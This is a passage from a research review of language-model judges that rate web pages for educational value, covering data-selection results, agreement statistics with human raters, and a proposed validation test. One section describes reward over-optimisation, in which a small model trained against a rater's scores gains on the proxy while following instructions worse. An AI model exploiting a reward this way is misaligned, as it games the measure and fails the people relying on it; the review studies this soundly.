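The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favors highly rated documents. As τ approaches 0, only the highest-rated documents are selected, and as it grows, the draw becomes random and ratings stop mattering. At τ = 2, the value that worked best overall, a document has 1.65 times the weight of one rated one standard deviation lower. A document two standard deviations above average has about seven times the weight of one two below, so some low-rated documents are still selected.

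They used this method to choose 30 billion of 260 billion tokens and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on those tokens. The average covers ten benchmark tasks.

| Text chosen by educational value | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| highest-rated only | 46.7% | 10.59 |
| random, better odds for high ratings (τ = 2) | 46.7% | 8.91 |
| purely random | 44.9% | 8.96 |
| random, better odds for low ratings (τ = 2) | 44.7% | 8.98 |
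| lowest-rated only | 40.3% | 11.23 |
| purely random, 50% more text | 46.8% | 8.46 |

Sampling that favored highly rated text improved on random selection in all ten tasks. Taking only the highest-rated text raised accuracy on the easier ARC science questions from 57.5% to 66.6%, but lowered it on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 68.6% to 66.4%.

These results come from the version published at ICML 2024. An earlier version gives averages of 40.2% for the highest-rated text and 40.3% for the lowest-rated, with almost identical perplexities on every kind of text. Two opposite selections should not produce nearly the same model. Only the figures for the highest-rated text changed on publication, so the earlier experiment on that text had probably used low-rated text by mistake. In the published version, Wettig and colleagues thank others for noticing inconsistencies in the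 first. The early version is therefore probably not good evidence that top-rated text harms a model.

Rating the whole collection took the equivalent of 520 hours on one H100 chip, and training one model took 200 hours. Training on 50% more random text would have reached the same average score as selection with only about 100 extra hours, so at this scale, selection used more compute than it saved. Ratings save compute overall when developers reuse them for many models or for much larger ones.

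### MuRating and Edu-QuRating

The model trained on text chosen by MuRating averaged 51.2% on English tasks, also beating the 48.7% average of a model trained on 50% more text chosen at random. Chen and colleagues also found a gain at a larger scale, when they trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The training data differed only in the 16.5% of tokens in languages other than English. The model trained on text chosen by MuRating averaged 57.2% on multilingual tasks, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on text chosen by a rater that had learned only from GPT-4o's comparisons.

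MuRating's labels combine four raters, so its success is only weak evidence about comparisons of educational value on their own. The model that Chen and colleagues trained with the QuRating method is a closer test. It scored 48.3%, slightly below the 48.7% for a model trained on 50% more text, chosen at random. Wettig and colleagues had found roughly the same, with scores of 46.7% and 46.8%.

Edu-QuRating scored modestly higher than FineWeb-Edu in single runs, 0.3903 compared with 0.3806. Garrod and colleagues changed only the web text, which made up 70% of the training mixture, and kept the mathematics and code the same. Most of the gain was on ARC and HellaSwag, while the scores on MMLU and its harder variant barely changed. On a test of teaching knowledge drawn from exams for teachers, the result depended on which version of the filter they used.

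All three Edu-QuRating mixtures in the paper beat the baseline, which is mildly reassuring, but they were all compared with the same baseline run. If that run happened to score low, all three mixtures would look better than they are. The paper's error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

### What a better benchmark score says about the labels

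QuRating's scores contain useful information. Models trained on its highest-rated and lowest-rated text had averages 6.4 percentage points apart, and they should have performed similarly if the labels were noise.

It is less clear that the useful information is about educational value. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) independently compared QuRating's ratings with other scores, including two of its own for readability and cleanliness, again using 1.3-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens. The cleanliness score rewards correct formatting and the absence of advertisements and stray links.

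| Text chosen by | Gain over random selection, average of eight tasks |
|---|---|
| educational value (QuRating) | +2.38 points |
| facts and trivia (QuRating) | +2.27 |
| readability | +2.11 |
| writing style (QuRating) | +2.05 |
| educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | +1.98 |
| cleanliness | +1.90 |

Selecting for educational value gave the largest gain among these criteria, but selecting for clean text gave about 80% as much. A judge that could only recognise clean text might therefore appear to be a decent judge of educational value. Writing style did almost as well as educational value here, though it barely helped in the experiments by Wettig and colleagues. The two studies used different benchmark tasks, so the ranking of criteria seems to depend partly on the tasks.

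Some evidence suggests that educational value contributes something other scores don't. Zhuang and colleagues also searched for the best weighted combination of 25 scores by training many small models on different selections. According to *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, educational value received the largest weight.

A benchmark score depends partly on how closely the training text matches what the benchmark tests. A filter that selects school science pages should raise the score on ARC's science questions, even if those pages are badly written. On the reading comprehension tasks used by Zhuang and colleagues, selecting data by QuRating's educational value rating lowered the average score from 30.0% to 28.1%.

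Many wrong labels can also go unnoticed in a score that reflects millions of documents. A filter that reliably preferred the worse of two good lessons might not hurt the model, because either lesson would have worked, but the difference would matter to a teacher choosing between them.

Even with perfect labels, a model could score poorly if the developer kept only the top documents and lost too much variety, so a poor score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. A better experiment would compare selections that match in subject and cleanliness and differ only in educational value.

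Comparing the scores with known facts about the documents is a more direct check. Garrod and colleagues scored roughly 15,800 teaching materials that came tagged with their intended level of education. The tags correlated at 0.62 with the score for overall educational level and at 0.64 with the score for primary suitability. All six scores together accounted for about 45% of the variation in tagged level. This is good evidence that the scores for audience measure something real. But the filter used the scores for accuracy, engagement and structure, which the tags can't check.

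### Using the scores as a reward

A rater can also score text that a model has just written. Garrod and colleagues used their raters this way to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,008 tasks that a teacher of early reading might give it. For each task, the model wrote several answers, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

They tried two rewards. One came from Edu-QuRating's scores, including those for teachers' guides. The other scored answer structure. It compared each answer with a good one from a much larger model and gave points for similar length, similar formatting and following the instructions. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen3-4B on 73 new tasks, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the trained model won.

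| Reward | Pedagogical quality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| answer structure | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Edu-QuRating scores | 77.7% | 40.5% |
| both | 81.1% | 68.2% |

With Edu-QuRating's scores alone, the answers seemed better as teaching material but worse as answers to the request, probably because the scores measure the qualities of a text, not whether it does what someone asked. If a teacher asks for three activities and the model writes five lively, well-ordered ones, the score wouldn't necessarily fall. Garrod and colleagues consider this kind of over-optimisation plausible but say that their test doesn't establish the cause. With 73 tasks, the standard error is up to about 6 percentage points, so 40.5% is not decisively below 50%, though it is far below the 64.9% for the other reward.

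Researchers have seen the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that training too hard against a learned reward eventually makes the true result worse. In a medical example from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising and reached 72%.

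Only some errors in a score cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the order stays the same. The harmful errors are those linked to whatever the training favours. If a rater overvalues tidy headings, a model trained on that rater's scores can learn to add headings to everything.

Filtering web pages is a milder form of the same process, because the rater can only choose among pages that already exist, and few of them were written to score well. Wettig and colleagues show that, for a large enough collection, training a model on documents drawn with weights $\exp(s_i/\tau)$ approximates training it on random text and then using the ratings as a reward, where τ limits how far the model may drift in the second step. Keeping only the top documents corresponds to removing that limit.

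The 77.7% for pedagogical quality also calls for some caution. The comparison instructions used the same criteria as the raters for teachers' guides, so the model was partly tested on criteria it had been trained on. A language model, not teachers, chose the winners.

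## Agreement with human raters

People and language models broadly agree about which web pages are more educational. But most of the evidence comes from grades or very easy pairs, so it doesn't show how often a model and a teacher would choose the same page when both are decent.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge and people choose the same document. Guessing gives 50%.

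Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share $P_o$ of the documents, and would agree on a share $P_e$ if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Suppose a teacher and a judge each call 80% of pages "not educational". By chance alone they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pages. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. When the task is to choose between two documents in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the pair accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6.

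The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a document's two ranks, and none of the $n$ documents tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The mean offset is the judge's average grade minus the people's average grade. The table shows all four measures for two imaginary judges that grade five pages from 0 to 5.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
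| celebrity gossip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| review of a tea | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| news story about an eruption | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| encyclopedia entry on volcanoes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| lesson on fractions | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Pair accuracy | | 100% | 80% |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Kappa | | −0.19 | 0 |
| Mean offset | | +1 | 0 |

Judge 1's grade for each page is the human raters' grade plus a constant. The two grades never match, so its kappa is below zero, but it ranks the pages in the same order as the raters do.

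The offset does matter for a filter with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 3, the people would keep two pages and Judge 1 would keep three. Raising the threshold to 4 fixes that, but no new threshold would repair Judge 2's ranking. (A real scale has a top, so a generous judge may also give a 5 to pages that people grade 4 and 5, and then it loses the order between them.)

Kappa can mislead in another way when one label is very common. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), which describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, a large model agreed with reference labels for the reader's education level on 96% of pages, and a small one on 98%. But the large model had the higher kappa, 0.88 against 0.79, because its chance agreement was 72%, compared with 91% for the small one.

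### Clear cases

QuRating reports the highest agreement with people. Wettig and colleagues chose 40 documents they considered clearly high in educational value, such as Khan Academy lessons, and 40 clearly low, such as gossip. GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with them on 98.2% of the 1,600 pairs of a high and a low document. The sources they list for the high set add up to only 32 documents, so the true number of pairs may be smaller. Agreement was similar for writing style and required expertise, but only 91.9% for facts and trivia.

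This was a sensible check that the prompt worked at all, but an easy one, because the two sets of documents came from different genres. A model that simply ranked textbooks above reality TV transcripts would get nearly every pair right. The human judgments were the researchers' own, and the researchers had also written the prompt. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they used these documents to tune the prompt.

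The number of pairs also makes the result look more precise than it is. Each document appears in 40 pairs, and the judge made only about 29 mistakes, so one misjudged document could account for all of them.

### Grades for 511 web pages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, collected a more informative set of human ratings. They took English pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had graded for FineWeb-Edu, 100 for each grade from 0 to 4 and the 11 available with a grade of 5. Fifteen colleagues from their lab, including some of the paper's authors, graded the pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their guidelines. Nearly all of them had technical degrees.

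Each page received three grades. At least two of the three matched on 78.5% of pages, compared with the 44% expected if each grade were chosen at random from the six options. However, a page with grades of 1, 1 and 4 counts as a match. On about 14% of pages, the highest and lowest grades were at least three points apart.

The raters needed training to agree this well, whereas the model judges received only the prompt. In a pilot without a training session, some raters partly misunderstood the task despite having the written guidelines.

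Ali and colleagues then had 12 open-weight models grade machine translations of the pages into 35 European languages. The prompt stayed in English. Each model graded each page three times, and the researchers combined its grades in the same way as the human ones. The p-values they report imply roughly these Spearman correlations with the human grades:

| Judge | Lowest of 35 languages | Highest |
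|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The figures for the two smallest Llama models are probably a little too low, because those models often gave invalid grades and the calculation assumes a grade for every page. Translation errors may have lowered all the figures slightly.

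Size is a weak guide to which model judges best, at least above a few billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B did better than Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. General benchmarks may not be a much better guide. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) chose Llama 3.3 70B as the judge for a filter of German web pages, partly because it averaged 71.1 on five general tests, against 58.4 for Gemma 3 27B. But Gemma 3 27B was the best of the 12 models at ranking pages as people did.

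The small models that Ali and colleagues trained on the grades of the three best judges agreed with human raters about as well as the judges did. With the best design, their correlations averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 across the 35 languages. They did slightly better than the judges, partly because their fractional scores produce fewer ties. This is direct evidence that a small model can preserve a judge's agreement with people, although these models learned from grades, not comparisons.

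A correlation can be translated into a rough pair accuracy. For bell-shaped scores without ties,

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.7 gives about 75%. That is far below QuRating's 98.2%, and the difference in the documents is probably the main reason.

### Why even sampling raises the correlation

Even 75% is probably too high for random web pages. High grades are rare on the web, but Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of pages from almost every grade. Their sample therefore contains many easy-to-rank pairs, such as a textbook chapter and an advertisement.

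Suppose a judge's grade is the human grade plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the grades from 0 to 4 are equally common, they have a variance of 2, and the ordinary correlation between judge and people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2+1}} \approx 0.82.$$

Suppose the same judge grades a collection in which 20% of pages deserve a 0, 60% a 1, 15% a 2, 4% a 3 and 1% a 4. The variance of the deserved grades falls to about 0.6, and the correlation falls to 0.61. The judge makes the same errors, but there are fewer large differences between pages to outweigh them. The Spearman correlation falls similarly.

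The effect on pairs is just as large. About 49% of pairs in the sample of 511 pages are at least two grades apart by Llama's original grades, compared with 14% in the imaginary collection.

Sampling evenly across grades is useful because a random sample of 511 pages would contain hardly any excellent ones. To estimate agreement across the whole web, a developer can weight each page by how common its grade is. A developer filtering an educational collection such as FineWeb-Edu needs a different estimate, because its grades span a narrower range.

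### How generous the judges are

Some language models give higher grades than people do. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, three students from a master's course on language processing graded each of 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Their grades were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B.

That figure may not apply to ordinary web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores changed most when a model rewrote them in Wikipedia style. Style may have misled the judge more on these documents than on others. They then sampled evenly across the judge's grades, which can produce an offset even if the judge has no bias.

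A noisy judge can look too generous on pages chosen for their high grades, even if its average grade for the whole pool is correct. Suppose pages in the pool average 1.2, and 70% of the variation in the judge's grades reflects real differences. If researchers choose pages that the judge grades 2.5 on average, some will be included only because the judge happened to overrate them. People should give the chosen pages about 1.2 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.2) ≈ 2.1 on average, 0.4 points less than the judge did.

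Some models also grade more generously than others. On the English versions of their 511 pages, Ali and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B tended to grade about one point above the human raters, while Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 3.1 24B matched the human scale well. Gemma was therefore among the worst models at giving the exact grade but the best at ranking. A fixed threshold of 3 would keep more pages with Gemma than with the other two, so Ali and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed share of the top-ranked pages instead.

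An average difference of 0.77 can't show whether the judge scores some pages more generously than others, which is what matters for pairwise judgements.

### Teachers looking for lesson material

The raters so far were researchers and students, but Sebastian and Hoppe (2025), in *Validating LLM-Generated Relevance Labels for Educational Resource Search*, studied people who plan or research lessons. The twelve participants were student teachers, working teachers and education researchers. They searched the web for material for grades 5 to 10 and commented aloud on what they found. One author then used their comments to score the material as 0 (not relevant), 1 (partly relevant) or 2 (highly relevant).

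Several models then graded the same documents. Their prompts contained either two generic criteria (trustworthiness and relevance to the topic) or longer lists of criteria about teaching. Two of the lists came from earlier research and two from the participants' comments. The table shows kappas for models that read the documents' text.

| Judge | 2 generic criteria | 12 from research | The same 12 in 5 groups | 10 from participants | 5 from participants |
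|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.257 | 0.650 | 0.498 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| Claude | 0.379 | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.151 | 0.214 | 0.374 | 0.308 | 0.241 |
| Phi-4 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.377 | 0.243 | 0.198 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's kappa rose from 0.257 to 0.639 with the participants' ten criteria. But criteria from research did equally well, and Phi-4 got worse with the participants' criteria. Specific criteria can help a great deal, but there is little sign that they have to come from the people whose judgements the model is meant to match.

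The study is small and may overstate the agreement. Sebastian and Hoppe kept only 19 of the 72 search tasks, from seven participants, because the comments on the others were ambiguous. Ambiguous comments presumably often concern documents that are hard to judge, so excluding those tasks may have raised the agreement. The participants' criteria also came from the same sessions as the grades, which gives those criteria an advantage.

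Relevance to a lesson plan also differs from educational value. An excellent page on fractions is irrelevant to a teacher who needs something on photosynthesis. The participants' five main criteria included whether the source was credible and whether the material was free, and a reader usually can't tell either from an anonymous excerpt.

With the five participant criteria, GPT-3.5-turbo's kappa was 0.613 when it saw ten passages from different parts of a document, but 0.255 when it saw only the first 5,000 characters. Teachers often want one usable part of a long document, and the opening may not contain it. This matters for the short excerpts in QuRating and Edu-QuRating, because 512 tokens is usually less text than 5,000 characters.

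### Disagreement among people as a ceiling

No judge can agree with everyone when people disagree with one another. Suppose a share $q$ of teachers prefer the more popular of two lessons. Two randomly chosen teachers agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

while a judge that always picks the more popular lesson agrees with a random teacher with probability $q$. The judge does better if its opponent is a majority vote, because the vote cancels some of the individual differences.

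| Teachers who prefer the more popular lesson | Two teachers agree | Best judge and one teacher | Best judge and majority of three | Best judge and majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% | 99% | almost 100% |

A model's accuracy on pairs of documents means little without a measure of how far the raters agreed. On pairs of lessons that divide teachers 60 to 40, about 65% is the highest accuracy a model can expect against the majority vote of three teachers. The same accuracy would be poor on pairs that raters find easy to judge, such as a lesson and a gossip column.

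The table also shows that agreement between two people is not the ceiling. A judge can agree with each person more than people agree with one another, and this happened in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. Six people labelled 1,150 documents, in two groups of three with 575 documents each. They labelled the subject, the type of document, the depth of reasoning and the education level. These are the kappas, averaged over the four categories:

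| Person | With the other two people, average | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Careless mistakes could explain this. Suppose there are two possible labels, each person gives the right one 80% of the time, and a model gives it 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two people agree on 68% of documents, but a person and the model agree on 77%. The table alone can't confirm that a model labels better than people, since the model could also match people on the easy documents and be wrong on the ones that matter most.

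The two models agreed with each other even more, with a kappa of 0.81. That could mean that both are usually right or that they make the same mistakes.

None of these figures measures agreement on educational value. "Education level" in this study means the background a reader needs, from general audience to expert, and the average combines it with three other categories. The models agreed with each other much more on education level than on technical correctness. On a separate random sample, DeepSeek-V3's average kappa with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.89 for education level and 0.60 for technical correctness. Filters that rely on a model judge to recognise factual errors may therefore be unreliable.

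Disagreement among raters limits correlations as well. If the true grades have variance $V$ and each rating has an error with variance $e$, even a perfect judge's correlation with the average of $k$ ratings is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + e/k}}.$$

For the 511 pages, $V = 1.5$ and $e = 0.75$ are plausible guesses that would fit the spread of the human grades. With three ratings per page, the ceiling would then be about 0.93. Disagreement among the raters therefore probably explains only a small part of why the judges reached only about 0.7.

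### When the human answer isn't the better one

A language model that disagrees with people may still be right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, using messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. Three trained people and five language models labelled about 2,500 messages, each with one or more of 72 codes such as "grading" and "unit planning".

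The researchers measured agreement as the number of codes two labellers shared, divided by the number either used. If one person chooses "grading" and "unit planning" and another chooses only "grading", the agreement is 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between people and models, so by the usual standard the models were much worse.

Then an education researcher with school teaching experience compared sets of codes for the same message without knowing who had produced them. In 515 comparisons between a person and a model with a clear winner, the expert preferred the person's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. The models differed considerably:

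| Model | Share of clear wins against people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

People sometimes agreed with one another on an answer that the expert rejected. They agreed fairly well (0.48) on when to use a code about English language skills, but where a person and a model disagreed about using it, the expert supported 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the people's. The people had apparently learned to apply the code too narrowly. For a code about adapting tasks to pupils of different ability, the expert instead supported 86% of the people's uses and 27% of the models'.

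These results show that agreement between raters doesn't always reflect the quality of their judgments, but with only one expert, they don't show that the models were as good as the people. A different expert might have sided with the human labellers more often. The task was also unlike comparing web pages, but agreement could easily be misleading for educational documents too, especially if the raters have all attended the same training session. For example, three raters who mistakenly believe that summer comes from the Earth being closer to the Sun would all prefer a lesson that teaches this.

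### The missing test

None of these studies asked people which of two random or closely matched documents had more educational value and then compared their choices with a judge's token probabilities, combined over both orders of the pair. QuRating's pairs were easy, and the raters of the 511 pages graded each page separately. The accuracy that Garrod and colleagues report for Edu-QuRating is agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, not with educators.

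A direct test would not need to be large. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of 400 pairs, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points. This assumes the pairs are independent, so each document should appear in only one pair, which requires 800 documents.

Half of the pairs could be random and the other half closely matched, such as two pages near a filter's cutoff. The results for the two halves should stay separate, because the random pairs show how well the judge describes the collection, while the close pairs show whether it can choose between two decent lessons. With 200 pairs in each half, the margin of error at 80% agreement grows to about ±5.5 percentage points.

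The raters should be teachers of the age group in the prompt. They should get the same excerpts and instructions as the judge, and half of them should see each pair in the opposite order. If five teachers judge every pair and spend two minutes on each, the work takes about 67 hours. The five votes on each pair show how divided the teachers are. To estimate how well a person does, a researcher can compare each teacher's votes with the majority vote of the other four, and then compare the judge's votes with the same majority.

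The judge gives only 800 one-token answers, two for each pair. The researcher should record the probabilities of "A" and "B" from both orders to test the judge's confidence as well as its accuracy. Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always produce the same winner, so the two methods are equally accurate, but the researcher can compare each average with the share of teachers who chose the favoured document. In the earlier example, the two methods gave 0.631 and 0.881. If four of five teachers choose the favoured document, the squared errors are about 0.029 and 0.007, so the log-odds average is closer. Over 400 pairs, one method might prove consistently better.

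A few crude rules, such as choosing the page with more headings or the higher FineWeb-Edu score, would also provide a useful baseline on the same pairs. If the judge matches the teachers on 78% of pairs and the headings rule matches them on 74%, the judge adds little. A second group of teachers could re-examine the pairs on which the judge and the first group disagreed, with time to check the facts and without knowing which page each had chosen. This would show how many of the judge's apparent errors were the raters' errors.

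A version that needs no new human ratings is possible now, because Ali and colleagues have published theirs. The 511 pages form 511 × 510/2 = 130,305 pairs, and the page with the higher human grade in each pair can count as the raters' choice. If the human grades are spread about as evenly as Llama's were, roughly 19% of the pairs are ties, which leaves more than 100,000 pairs to use.

Each page appears in 510 of those pairs, so the margin of error depends far more on the number of pages than on the number of pairs. A researcher can estimate this margin by repeatedly drawing 511 pages at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the accuracy each time. Pairs one grade apart would serve as the close pairs. The judge's prompt would have to ask about usefulness for teaching up to grade-school level, because the raters used that definition.

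The raters weren't teachers, and a rater who gives one page a 3 and another a 2 might still choose the lower-scored page in a direct comparison. But testing a sample of 2,000 pairs would take only 4,000 one-token answers from the judge and no new human work.
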